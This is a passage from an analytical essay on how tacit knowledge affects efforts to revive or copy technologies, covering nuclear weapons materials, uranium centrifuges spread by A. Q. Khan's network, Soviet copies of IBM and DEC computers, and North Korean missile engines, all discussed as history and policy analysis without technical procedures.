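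Britain mainly lost people who worked together regularly. A retired designer may remember how he arranged the pipes in a compartment, but building a submarine also requires purchasers who know which supplier can make a valve, planners who know in what order to build the sections, and officials who can tell when a contractor is in trouble. Suppliers also leave the business if they get no orders for several years. Sims's transactional knowledge describes this better than Collins's unrecognized knowledge does, because the know-how lay largely in how the groups dealt with one another.

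The remedies therefore differ. Chemists could find the Fogbank impurity by investigation, without help from anyone who had worked in the old plant. Britain could only rebuild its submarine workforce and suppliers by building submarines, or borrow them from a country that was still building them, because investigating the *Vanguard* would not have produced either. The F-1 lies between the two. Engineers could recover the shape of its parts from a stored engine, but making it the old way would have required training welders. The planned modern version avoided much of this by using newer manufacturing methods.

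### How Los Alamos preserves weapons knowledge

Los Alamos National Laboratory now treats preserving knowledge as a distinct job. Its National Security Research Center, a classified library, employs librarians, archivists, historians and publications specialists. According to the laboratory's *The Vault* (2024), these staff also serve other weapons sites and the Department of Defense. An earlier issue, *The Vault* (2020), describes six laboratories at the center that preserve and digitize materials dating back to the start of the nuclear programme.

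Some of the old records are useful in production. Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado, made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The head of Los Alamos National Laboratory's weapons data division writes in the laboratory's magazine that Rocky Flats workers documented every process in detail, and that the laboratory makes better-informed decisions because of it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). He gives no example, and his division looks after such records, but his account suggests that Rocky Flats left much more useful records than the Fogbank facility did.

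Los Alamos has built a search tool, Terrier, to help people find what they need among more than two million documents from the laboratory, Rocky Flats and elsewhere. It runs on the laboratory's classified network. The developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped how the main concepts relate to one another. They then had to link each document to the map, which they estimated would take a person about 2,000 years. Older software for reading typed and handwritten pages made so many errors that it often misfiled documents.

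In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. When a user types a question, Terrier returns results from documents that address it rather than composing a general answer, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. The team also had to limit people to the files that their clearance and work entitled them to see. These limits protect secrets, but they may also keep a useful document from someone who does not yet know that she needs it.

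Terrier can help most when somebody wrote down an important fact and later readers lost track of it. It could not have retrieved a warning about the Fogbank impurity, because nobody had written one. But if a plant recorded the composition of its ingredients and the quality of each batch, a later investigator might notice a pattern that the makers had missed. This is a good reason to keep raw measurements and notes on failures as well as the final procedure.

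The magazine also calls for mentoring and "the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" for lessons that manuals and databases do not contain. Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, points out that most of the people who created the laboratory's 80 years of records are no longer there. The laboratory can learn from those people only through the records, but it can still have newcomers work beside its current experts.

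Even perfect records would not keep a production line open. Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) still listed staffing gaps, deteriorating infrastructure and limited markets and suppliers among the risks to weapons production.

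## Copied uranium centrifuges in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

The United States struggled to revive Fogbank, a material it had invented itself, whereas Pakistan, Iran and Libya tried to copy a machine that others had invented, the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium. Their designs all derived from plans that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Pakistan built a working plant and went on to make nuclear weapons. Iran made slow progress for decades. Libya had no working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Their plans were similar, so the plans alone cannot explain why their results were so different.

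Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. A centrifuge raises that share slightly by spinning uranium in gas form, which drives more of the heavier isotope outwards. Because the gain is so small, a plant links many centrifuges together. A country therefore has to build one centrifuge that works, then make many more and keep them all running.

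### The plans Khan took

Khan worked for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took centrifuge plans home. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the plans were worth less than people usually assume. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers chose particular materials, dimensions and tolerances. Pakistan's engineers therefore had the same trouble with the plans as British laser builders had with the equations for their electrodes.

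Khan had spent time at the source, which usually helped the laboratories Collins studied. But he did not bring the designers' reasoning with him, and in that respect he resembled the unsuccessful middlemen in the laser study.

Pakistan had been planning to build a simpler centrifuge of its own and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's more complicated design. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, whereas countries that developed simpler centrifuges by themselves took two years on average. The theft may not account for the whole difference, because Pakistan was attempting a harder machine and some of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had much stronger industries.

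Pakistani industry could not supply everything the programme needed, so Khan bought parts through a network of foreign companies and agents. The programme succeeded even though it had to compete with a plutonium programme and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Pakistan may also have had help from China. Dennis cites news reports that China supplied a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he thinks this barely sped Pakistan up because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon.

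### What Khan's customers bought

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Montgomery, Iran and Libya had to work with incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a poor centrifuge, without quality control or help from anyone with the designers' experience. Khan later said that the two countries "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". The results mostly support his claim, although he had an obvious reason to play down what he had given them.

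Iran's nuclear programme dates from the mid-1980s. Its engineers had the materials they needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. According to Carrigan, the engineers eventually traced the problem to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands. The tiny amounts of sweat and skin they left on the parts were enough to unbalance a centrifuge, and the engineers solved this with fabric gloves.

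Carrigan uses this story to show how important tacit knowledge is. It is a good example of what Collins calls mismatched salience, since someone who always wears gloves may not think to mention them. Anyone who had assembled centrifuges before could have passed on the advice in one sentence. But by Carrigan's account, the Iranians found the answer without such a person, after losing some centrifuges and probably weeks of work to their ignorance. Many such oversights could add up to years, but one does not explain a delay of decades.

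Iran also started with a bad design. Its engineers recognized this, but according to Montgomery they could not test their first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Foreign governments also sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Khan's customers used the same parts, so outsiders who learned about one programme learned something about the others, and this knowledge helped them carry out the sabotage.

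Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, suggests that Iran's best scientists may have been reluctant to commit to building a bomb for the country's rulers, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. He also cites an Israeli intelligence estimate that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015 or 2016. That estimate is a poor measure of Iran's skill with centrifuges, because a government can hold back from making a weapon for political reasons. Iran eventually mastered enrichment, and from 2021 it was enriching uranium well beyond what power stations need.

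Libya did far less with its purchases, even though they were much larger. In 1997 it ordered a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, and it also received blueprints for a bomb. Hymans reports that when international inspectors came to remove the equipment after Libya gave up the programme, much of it was still in its original packing crates.

Khan had apparently promised Libya a turnkey system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used one. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Unlike someone buying a bread machine, the buyer of a plant in crates has to assemble the machines, find out why some of them fail and keep the rest running. Dennis adds that if the plant had worked, Libya would have depended on its supplier for all of these skills.

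The Libyan case is weak evidence that missing know-how stops a programme, because the Libyans left so many crates unopened that they hardly reached the stage where engineers would discover gaps in their knowledge. Libya had also not received all the equipment. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment there, and in 2003 the authorities intercepted the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying parts the agencies had tracked from the factory. Montgomery notes that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case it had less reason to assemble the plant quickly.

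### Small teams without foreign help

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could block. The usual lesson from Pakistan, Iran and Libya is the opposite, that centrifuges are hard to copy. If Kemp is right, these three states were unusual in how much help they sought, and a lack of tacit knowledge is a weak barrier to enrichment.

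Kemp reasons that the basic centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, has not become harder to make, while ordinary engineering has improved, information has spread, and once-rare tools have become common in workshops around the world. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier to building centrifuges but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

To test this, he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many or most developing countries could reach today. Studies that the American and British governments once kept secret support this view.

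Centrifuge teams could be very small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Australia's centrifuge programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's began with between ten and twenty people.

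This seriously challenges the idea that replication depends on tacit knowledge. These countries had no experienced builders to show them the techniques in person. If such contact were essential, most of them should have failed, or taken much longer than two years to complete a design.

This evidence has limits. Engineers in a country that had no foreign assistance may still have met foreign colleagues, and such meetings were easy in the early years. According to the National Security Archive, American officials worried about the spread of centrifuges partly because the West German and Dutch research was unclassified. Kemp's histories therefore do not show that people succeeded from documents alone, as the Nth Country physicists came close to doing. Technical directors may also underestimate the help they had, since people often dislike sharing credit. The two-year average covers only the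 design of a centrifuge, which is the first step in building a plant. Brazil's programme eventually involved more than a hundred people.

Kemp's evidence is also consistent with a role for more ordinary tacit knowledge. A country that can make a centrifuge unaided already has people who know how to machine parts accurately and find faults in fast-moving equipment. They learned much of this by practice in industries unrelated to uranium. Such skills become less necessary as manufacturers build them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

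On this reading, centrifuge designers' special knowledge became a weak barrier because general engineering skill became common. Kemp accepts that running a research and development programme is still difficult. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back. He thinks export controls remain useful in such cases, and for limiting the spread of more advanced centrifuges.

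### Management and the cost of help

The political scientist Jacques Hymans centres his explanation on this remaining difficulty. He counts seventeen projects in which political leaders were clearly committed to building a nuclear bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years.

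Technical difficulty doesn't explain why later nuclear weapons projects were slower, because they could read what earlier scientists had kept secret and buy what earlier engineers had invented. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per person at the start ($5,520) than those that succeeded ($3,773). Hymans argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't the cause, because the slowdown began in the 1970s and the treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s.

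Hymans blames management. In his account, the early projects did well because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and could make decisions on technical grounds. Many later projects were in states where a ruler could easily override the experts, reward flatterers and set colleagues against one another. China was an exception among the poorer countries. The general in charge of its project, Nie Rongzhen, protected the experts from Mao Zedong's political campaigns, and China exploded its first bomb nine years after the project began. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Its leaders distrusted and divided their scientists, and the programme came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers.

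Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Kemp asks whether a country could develop a centrifuge, and many of the countries he studied never tried to make a bomb. Hymans asks how long a government that was determined to get a bomb took to get one. A small team could therefore complete a centrifuge in two years even if its government took seventeen years to produce a weapon or never produced one.

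Hymans's explanation fits Libya well. It fits Pakistan less well, which succeeded despite poor oversight and rival programmes, and North Korea worse still, which succeeded under one of the most personal dictatorships in the world. He claims only that badly managed projects usually take longer and fail more often. A claim that allows exceptions is hard to test with ten recent cases, particularly since foreign governments also bombed or sabotaged some of the projects or intercepted their equipment.

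Hymans and Montgomery agree that foreign help can do harm. Hymans thinks a well-managed project can use it to move much faster, while a badly managed one may go backwards by relying on it. Montgomery made a similar case earlier in "Stop Helping Me", and his account of Khan's network explains how the harm happens. Imported technology depends on conditions in the country it came from, such as specialized factories and experienced engineers. A recipient without them may commit itself to a machine it cannot make or repair, and abandon a simpler one it could have managed. It then needs more foreign parts, which other governments can trace.

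The account is persuasive for Pakistan, which did drop a simpler centrifuge. It is less persuasive as a general rule because, as Montgomery points out, the states that seek assistance are often those least able to use it. Assisted programmes would then be slower than others even if the assistance helped a little. Nobody knows how quickly Iran or Libya would have developed a centrifuge without Khan.

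### What differed between the recipients

North Korea was also a customer of the same network. According to Montgomery, it chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya did and quickly began making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Khan did not noticeably speed up its first bomb, since its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. But its engineers used the technology they bought to produce centrifuges domestically, so the failures elsewhere were not simply due to the seller.

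The recipients differed most clearly in whether local engineers could make and repair the machines, and whether their government kept the work going. Pakistan had enough capable people to finish a difficult design despite bad plans, and its leaders wanted the result enough to wait. Iran also had capable people and sent many abroad for training, but it stayed with a poor machine for a long time while other countries tried to obstruct it. It persisted and eventually succeeded. Libya had the most complete package but the fewest people who could use it, and it stopped after six years.

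Organisation also mattered, though it is unclear from these cases how much. Montgomery criticises how all three countries ran their programmes, so bad management cannot by itself explain why Pakistan succeeded and Libya did not. All three started with much the same centrifuge design, so its difficulty explains delay better than it explains failure.

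## Soviet copies of IBM and DEC computers

Unlike Libya, which had few people who could assemble the centrifuges it bought, the Soviet Union had plenty of engineers when it set out to copy American computers in the late 1960s. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became chief designer of the copies, counts 26 institutes and design bureaus already developing computers and their parts. The country also had IBM's manuals and programs and some of its machines. Even so, its copies of the IBM System/360 went into production seven or eight years after the originals, and most models were less reliable.

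The Soviet Union and its East European allies called these copies the Unified System (ES in its Russian abbreviation) or Ryad, which means "row" or "series". Programs are text, so anyone with a copy can make another, but the processors, disks and chips that run them had to be made in Soviet-bloc factories. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Goodman (1979) separates a product from the technology behind it, by which he means the know-how to define, design, build, maintain and use the product. The Soviet Union wanted this know-how as well as the product that IBM's customers received.

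### Why the planners chose IBM's design

A processor executes instructions from a fixed list, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and every program ends up as a sequence of these instructions. Two computers with the same list and the same data formats are compatible, meaning they can run each other's programs, even if their circuits are completely different. IBM designed the System/360, announced in 1964, as a family of compatible machines of different sizes. A small railway yard could track its wagons on a small model, and a larger yard could run the same programs on a larger one. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s.

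Soviet users got a machine with very few programs and no service, so they wrote the programs themselves, usually in the machine's own numerical code, and did their own repairs. Their modifications often made it impossible to share programs even with another owner of the same model. The first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records. Goodman doubts that the factory made more than 1,000 of them.

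A Soviet machine that could execute IBM's instruction set could in principle run software that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years developing. The software was fairly easy to get. IBM had to supply programs and manuals to thousands of sites worldwide, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold some of the manuals in translation. Several countries in the bloc had bought IBM machines legally, which entitled them to join SHARE, the main association of IBM users.

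Soviet planners took years to decide to copy IBM. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review* 4(3), a senior Soviet academician leaked the plan in about 1964, but the official history dates the decision to December 1969. V. K. Levin, whose design bureau prepared the pilot project in six months of 1967, describes the years between in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The institute that had designed the BESM-6, the best Soviet scientific computer, doubted that software compatibility was a good idea. Other officials preferred a French partner, or a licence from ICL in Britain or Siemens in West Germany, whose machines closely resembled IBM's. The French talks failed, and the government did not find the foreign currency for a licence in time. IBM's documentation was the most complete, and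 East Germany was already copying IBM.

The choice ended some domestic lines but not all. Designers in Minsk had wanted to develop a new generation of their own small and medium machines but never got to build it. Their plant switched from the Minsk-32 to the smallest Soviet model of the Ryad, the ES-1020, and had stopped making the Minsk-32 by the end of 1975. Factories kept making the BESM-6 until 1983 and delivered 454 in total, but it had lost any prospect of becoming the country's general-purpose machine. Its designers' institute moved on to a line of supercomputers called Elbrus.

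### Adapting IBM's programs

The designers could not use IBM's lowest layer of software. In most System/360 models, each instruction sets off a microprogram, a stored sequence of tiny steps that route signals through the processor. The timing of these steps has to suit the circuits. IBM had written its microprograms for circuits assembled from separate components, but the Ryads used integrated circuits, which ran at different speeds. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes IBM's microprograms as practically useless on the copies. There was some evidence that the designers of the ES-1020 had tried to use them anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed. After that, they wrote their own microprograms, which gave the same result as IBM's for every instruction.

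The next layer, the operating system, manages a computer's memory, its disks and the jobs waiting to run. How well it transferred depended on how closely the hardware matched the original's. The East German ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs on it without problems, but Hungarian users tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 and failed. Soviet programmers eventually adapted both of IBM's main operating systems. They left the commands and messages in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

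Western experts estimated that adapting the systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA blamed many small differences between the machines, the low morale of young programmers who found the work tedious, and a lack of experience in assembling and testing large programs. Its analysts wrote that such skills "are not easily acquired from literature evaluation".

This is striking because source code and manuals are among the most explicit forms of knowledge. Nobody needed to understand the operating system to use it on the ES-1040, but on a machine that differed from IBM's in many small ways, programmers had to find out what each part of the system assumed about the hardware, which meant recovering much of what its designers had known. CIA analysts also thought that Soviet programmers lacked a deep understanding of why IBM had structured its systems as it had, and noted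 that they had made no significant improvements to them. The comparison with IBM covers only elapsed time, so if fewer people did the work, copying still saved a good deal of labour.

The Soviet Union chose IBM's design mainly for the application programs written for it, but the benefit was slow to arrive. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), many IBM programs were unsuitable because they were meant for organisations that worked differently from Soviet ones. Others needed more memory or disk space than a typical Ryad had. Most programs running on Ryads in 1977 were rewritten versions of programs for the Minsk-32, the Soviet computer that the Ryad had replaced. A later operating system from Minsk included an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, so that users could run their Minsk-32 software unchanged.

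### Making the hardware

In 1971 a senior Soviet planner hinted that users would have 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads by the end of 1975. The CIA estimated that the whole bloc had built about 1,700 by then. The machines also fell short of their specifications. The figures below, from the same CIA report, give speeds in thousands of operations per second and memory in thousands of characters.

| Model | Main producer | Planned speed | Actual speed | Planned memory | Usual memory |
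|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

People disagree about whether to call this reverse engineering. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) described the family as effectively a reverse engineering of the System/360. Goodman qualified this a year later, writing that nobody had copied a major computer system so closely that the copy and the original had interchangeable parts. The Ryads were a "functional duplication", which ran the same instructions and accepted the same connections but differed internally. The CIA likewise concluded that the designers had gained more from IBM's technical documents, both published and proprietary, than from studying IBM's hardware.

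The bloc's designers therefore had to solve most of the engineering problems themselves, and they depended on chips that Soviet factories struggled to make. Their basic chips, the 155 series, were meant to match a Texas Instruments series pin for pin, and the circuit diagrams in the first descriptions of the ES-1020 were identical to the American ones. But production ran into trouble, and later versions of the Soviet chips had an extra transistor to keep another one from switching off too slowly. American manufacturers dealt with the same problem by adding gold to precisely chosen spots on the chip. This was part of the manufacturing process, which the diagrams did not show and Soviet factories could not yet control well enough.

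The Polish ES-1032 shows how much the chips mattered. Designers in Wrocław built it outside the official programme, using genuine Texas Instruments chips. They fitted the processor, memory and input-output channels into one cabinet, where the Soviet models of the time needed three. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the Soviet equivalents of those chips were half as good and that, because the architecture was the same, only the components could explain the difference. This slightly overstates the case, because the Polish team had also departed from the project's standards by choosing larger circuit boards, a newer kind of memory and different power supplies. Soviet designers were not free to make the same choices. The military forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent. In 1976, two years after the Polish machine, Soviet engineers finished one that was slightly faster but used nearly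 twice as much power.

The ES-1050, one of the largest models, went wrong for a different reason. Its designers mounted the chips on circuit boards with twelve layers of wiring. American engineers typically used no more than four for boards this crowded, because each extra layer spoils more boards during manufacture. The chips they chose also ran extremely hot, and some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after delivery. The CIA suspected that the designers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards and had not noticed that American enthusiasm had since cooled. If so, the articles misled them much as the early laser papers had misled their readers. An engineer who regularly talked to American manufacturers would probably have heard about the problems with multilayer boards.

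Disks were the worst problem. Most Ryads came with either Bulgarian drives that held about 7 million characters or imported Western drives that held 30 million. Bulgaria had obtained help with assembling drives but apparently not the technology to make the magnetic heads that read and write data, so it bought large numbers of heads in the West.

East Germany copied most literally and had the best results. It secretly acquired an IBM computer or its main parts, which its engineers took apart to measure the components and circuits. Even with the hardware to examine, they needed at least 7,000 person-years before prototypes were ready for production. But East Germany's ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the closest IBM model, and an American manufacturer who examined one reportedly found it highly reliable. East German engineers also had better access to Western components and worked closely with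 West German firms, so it is unclear how much of their success came from taking the IBM machine apart.

### Minicomputers and smaller circuits

Soviet planners paid little attention to minicomputers, small machines for laboratories and factories, until the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) brought out the PDP-11 in 1970. In 1974 the Ryad partners set up a second joint programme, the SM series, and adopted the PDP-11's architecture for it. Przhijalkovskiy says they chose it for the same reasons they had chosen IBM's. An industrial ministry was already making the M-6000, a minicomputer modelled on one from Hewlett-Packard.

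The new standard also affected machines that drew little on American designs. Engineers in Yerevan had designed the Nairi-3, the first Soviet computer with integrated circuits, but no other machine could run its programs. After 1975 they produced a successor with a structure much like the PDP-11's.

DEC eventually put its next family of computers, the VAX, on single chips. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), one of these chips carried a message in broken Russian for Soviet reverse engineers, which translates as "VAX — when you care enough to steal the very best". The message suggests that DEC's engineers expected the chip to be copied, but it isn't evidence that anyone got a copy to work.

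Computers became harder to copy as their circuits shrank. East German engineers could dismantle a 1960s IBM computer and trace its wiring from part to part. Copying a processor that fits on one chip requires a microscope to see the circuit and a factory that can make features equally small. Software also became harder to obtain. By 1980 IBM was moving parts of its operating system from programs that customers could read into proprietary microprograms inside the machine. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to respond by stealing from IBM itself, because the bloc could no longer rely on published material to stay compatible.

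### Following a moving target

Soviet engineers could not start copying a computer until the original existed, and a typical Soviet computer took at least three years to design. Przhijalkovskiy complains that its components were out of date by the time a customer received it. Copying therefore guaranteed a lag of several years, even if everything went smoothly.

Much of the delay in producing the first Ryads came before the engineering. The partners made their final choice of design in 1969, about five years into the seven- or eight-year gap between IBM's machines and the copies, although some teams had started work earlier. Production began in late 1972. The second generation, Ryad II, followed IBM's System/370 of 1970–71 and was only just entering production at the end of the decade. The lag was about as long as before, even though nobody had to debate the choice of design again.

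Staying compatible with IBM also delayed some improvements. Virtual memory, a feature of the System/370, lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory. According to the CIA, Soviet or East German engineers could have added their own version to earlier models, but those machines would not have run IBM's operating system, so the engineers waited and implemented it as IBM had.

The CIA's analysts put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow, predicting that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the American lead at between at least three years in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Because these figures compare technologies rather than the computers in use, they do not show whether the prediction was right,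 but they suggest that the lag varied too much across technologies to be described by a single number.

The lag persisted partly because the Soviet electronics industry long refused to make the chips that the third generation of Ryads needed. A large computer required several hundred types of complex chip in small quantities, and manufacturers could not profit from such orders. They offered a few types of microprocessor instead, which would have made the new machines incompatible with IBM's and with earlier Ryads. The designers compromised by basing the first group of models on simpler chips. Przhijalkovskiy admits that this made it inevitable that the computers would fall further behind. By 1984 IBM and its competitors were using gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of circuits that the maker wires up to suit each order. He writes that Soviet factories had still not mass-produced them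 when the third generation ended.

Other companies that copied IBM did not fall behind in this way. The American firm RCA had built machines to IBM's architecture before the Soviet bloc did, and Goodman thought the Japanese had been the most successful at it. From 1976 Amdahl, an American company, and Fujitsu in Japan were selling System/370-compatible computers that used gate arrays, which IBM did not yet have, so they were ahead of IBM in components. They had advantages that the Soviet designers lacked, since Gene Amdahl had been one of the chief architects of the System/360 and Fujitsu worked closely with his company. Still, their example shows that a manufacturer can adopt another company's architecture without having worse chips.

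### The debate over the costs

Levin defends the decision by arguing that there was no better alternative. The domestic lines were incompatible with one another, and he says that nobody in the country had seriously tried to write a full set of system software, without which most organisations could do little with a computer. In his view, any Soviet architecture would have been a theoretical exercise that experts could argue over indefinitely. He also plays down the quarrel between supporters of IBM and of ICL that the historian Boris Malinovsky describes, because he thinks the two systems were so alike that the choice hardly mattered. Levin ran the pilot project, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Goodman's description of Soviet software before the Ryad supports his main point.

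Users did gain from the switch to Ryad (ES) computers. Earlier card readers crushed cards and jammed so often that some were out of action half the time. Disks became generally available for the first time, as did printers that could handle Russian text. By 1979, according to Przhijalkovskiy, ES machines made up about 72 percent of Soviet computers.

Copying probably did reduce Soviet skill in designing general-purpose computers, but there had been less skill to lose than critics imply when they say that it left the country unable to design its own. Engineers who spend their careers reproducing IBM's decisions get little practice in making such decisions, and the CIA's remark about Soviet programmers not understanding the structure of IBM's systems also suggests a loss of skill. But Soviet designers had followed Western models before the Ryad too. The BESM-6 had many features of the British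 Atlas, and the success of an earlier IBM series probably prompted the Ural family. The Ryad accounted for less than 20 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975, and military and scientific teams went on designing machines, though Goodman thought that even the Elbrus appeared to follow an American design, by Burroughs.

Dependence on IBM's software was a clearer drawback. Although Soviet programmers wrote a new operating system for the third generation, many users, especially government organisations, ran IBM's own systems on their Ryads. The bloc had also tried and failed to buy a blanket licence for the System/370's software.

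The most obvious difference from IBM was in service after delivery. American customers expected the manufacturer to show them how to use the machine and to repair it within hours or days. In the Soviet Union a repair could take a year. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used its equipment for three hours a day when the norm was fifteen. These problems came from the planning system rather than from a failure to understand IBM's hardware. A computer factory met its targets mainly by shipping processors, so its managers had no reason to spend money on customers. The plan also assigned each customer a supplier, so a dissatisfied customer could not go elsewhere. IBM's service depended on habits that its salesmen and engineers had learned from decades of selling office machines, and on a market that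 rewarded those habits, neither of which the Soviet Union copied.

The planned economy explains much of the Soviet lag, including the trouble with chips. The chemical industry could not or would not steadily supply the plastic that sealed them, and the military took the best chips before the computer factories got any. But East Germany also had a planned economy and built a much better machine, so planning cannot explain everything. East Germany made far fewer machines, about 100 a year by the end of 1975, and careful work is easier at that scale. Its engineers also had more contact with the West than Soviet engineers, who could rarely travel. The comparison suggests that this contact and good components made up for some of the faults of planning, though it does not show which helped more.

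Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that imitation becomes harder for everyone as technologies grow more complex. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War to China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. They say advanced weapons now combine so many demanding parts, and depend so much on the experience of the organisations that make them, that stolen designs and global trade no longer let a follower catch up cheaply. The Ryad fits this argument in one respect, because a computer needs good chips, boards, disks, plastics and programs, and weakness in any of them could hold back the whole machine.

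But the most complex parts of a computer were not always the hardest to copy. IBM's operating systems were among the most complicated things anyone had made by the 1960s, yet one of them ran unchanged on the ES-1040. Compatibility let the copiers use it without reproducing the work that went into it. Disk heads were much simpler, but Bulgaria had to import them. A follower also does not always need to match the leader. The Ryads were years behind IBM's machines but still gave Soviet offices a kind of computing they had not had before.

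## North Korea's missiles and foreign engines

Soviet engineers eventually published accounts of how they copied IBM's computers, but North Korea has published almost nothing about where its missile engines come from. Outsiders therefore rely on launch videos, intercepted cargoes and a few arrests. Most agree that the country's main liquid-fuel engines follow Soviet designs, but they disagree about whether North Korea bought finished engines, hired people who could make them or learned to make them at home.

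If North Korea, a poor and isolated country, reproduced several Soviet engines from samples, that would be one of the best counterexamples to the idea that copying a complex technology requires help from people who have made it work. If it bought the engines, its missiles are much weaker evidence of what its engineers can do.

### From the Scud to an intercontinental missile

The German missile analyst Markus Schiller reviewed North Korea's launches up to 2018 in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019). The table gives his record for the main liquid-fuel rockets.

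| Rocket | Engine | First known launch | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B | Soviet Scud engine | 1984 | Three successes; three more launches reportedly failed |
| Scud C | Scud engine | 1990 | One success and one further launch before export |
| Nodong | Larger engine of an old Soviet type | 1993 | One test before export |
| Unha satellite launcher | Cluster of Nodong engines | 2006 | Three failures, then a satellite in orbit in December 2012 |
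| Musudan | Engine of the Soviet R-27 submarine missile | 2016 | One success in about nine launches |
| Hwasong-12 | RD-250 type, one chamber | 2017 | Success in May after earlier failures |
| Hwasong-14 | RD-250 type, one chamber | July 2017 | Two successes |
| Hwasong-15 | RD-250 type, two chambers | November 2017 | One success |

In the thirty years to January 2014, North Korea launched only 30 rockets of Scud size or larger, and few of them failed. It launched another 64 by the end of 2018. According to Schiller, even experienced developers today need ten or more test flights for a new missile, yet North Korea never came close to that number before declaring one ready.

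The Musudan was the main exception to these successes. North Korea paraded it in 2010 and apparently put it into service without a test flight. When crews launched it in 2016, it failed repeatedly, often soon after ignition. North Korea had planned to use the same engine in a much larger missile. 38 North's *North Korea's Large Rocket Engine Test* (2016) describes an April 2016 ground test of two of these engines firing side by side.

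In September 2016 North Korea ground-tested a completely different engine. It tested the engine again on 18 March 2017, and the leader, Kim Jong Un, hailed the result as the "March 18 Revolution". Within nine months the engine had powered three new missiles, the last of which could apparently reach most of the continental United States.

### What a finished engine does not show

In a liquid-fuel engine, a turbopump (a pump driven by a turbine) forces fuel and an oxidizer into a chamber, where they burn and produce thrust. The pump must run at high speed without leaking or shaking itself apart. Engineers who have an engine to copy can measure all its parts, but they will find it much harder to tell from the finished metal how the maker treated it or how the welders kept thin parts from distorting.

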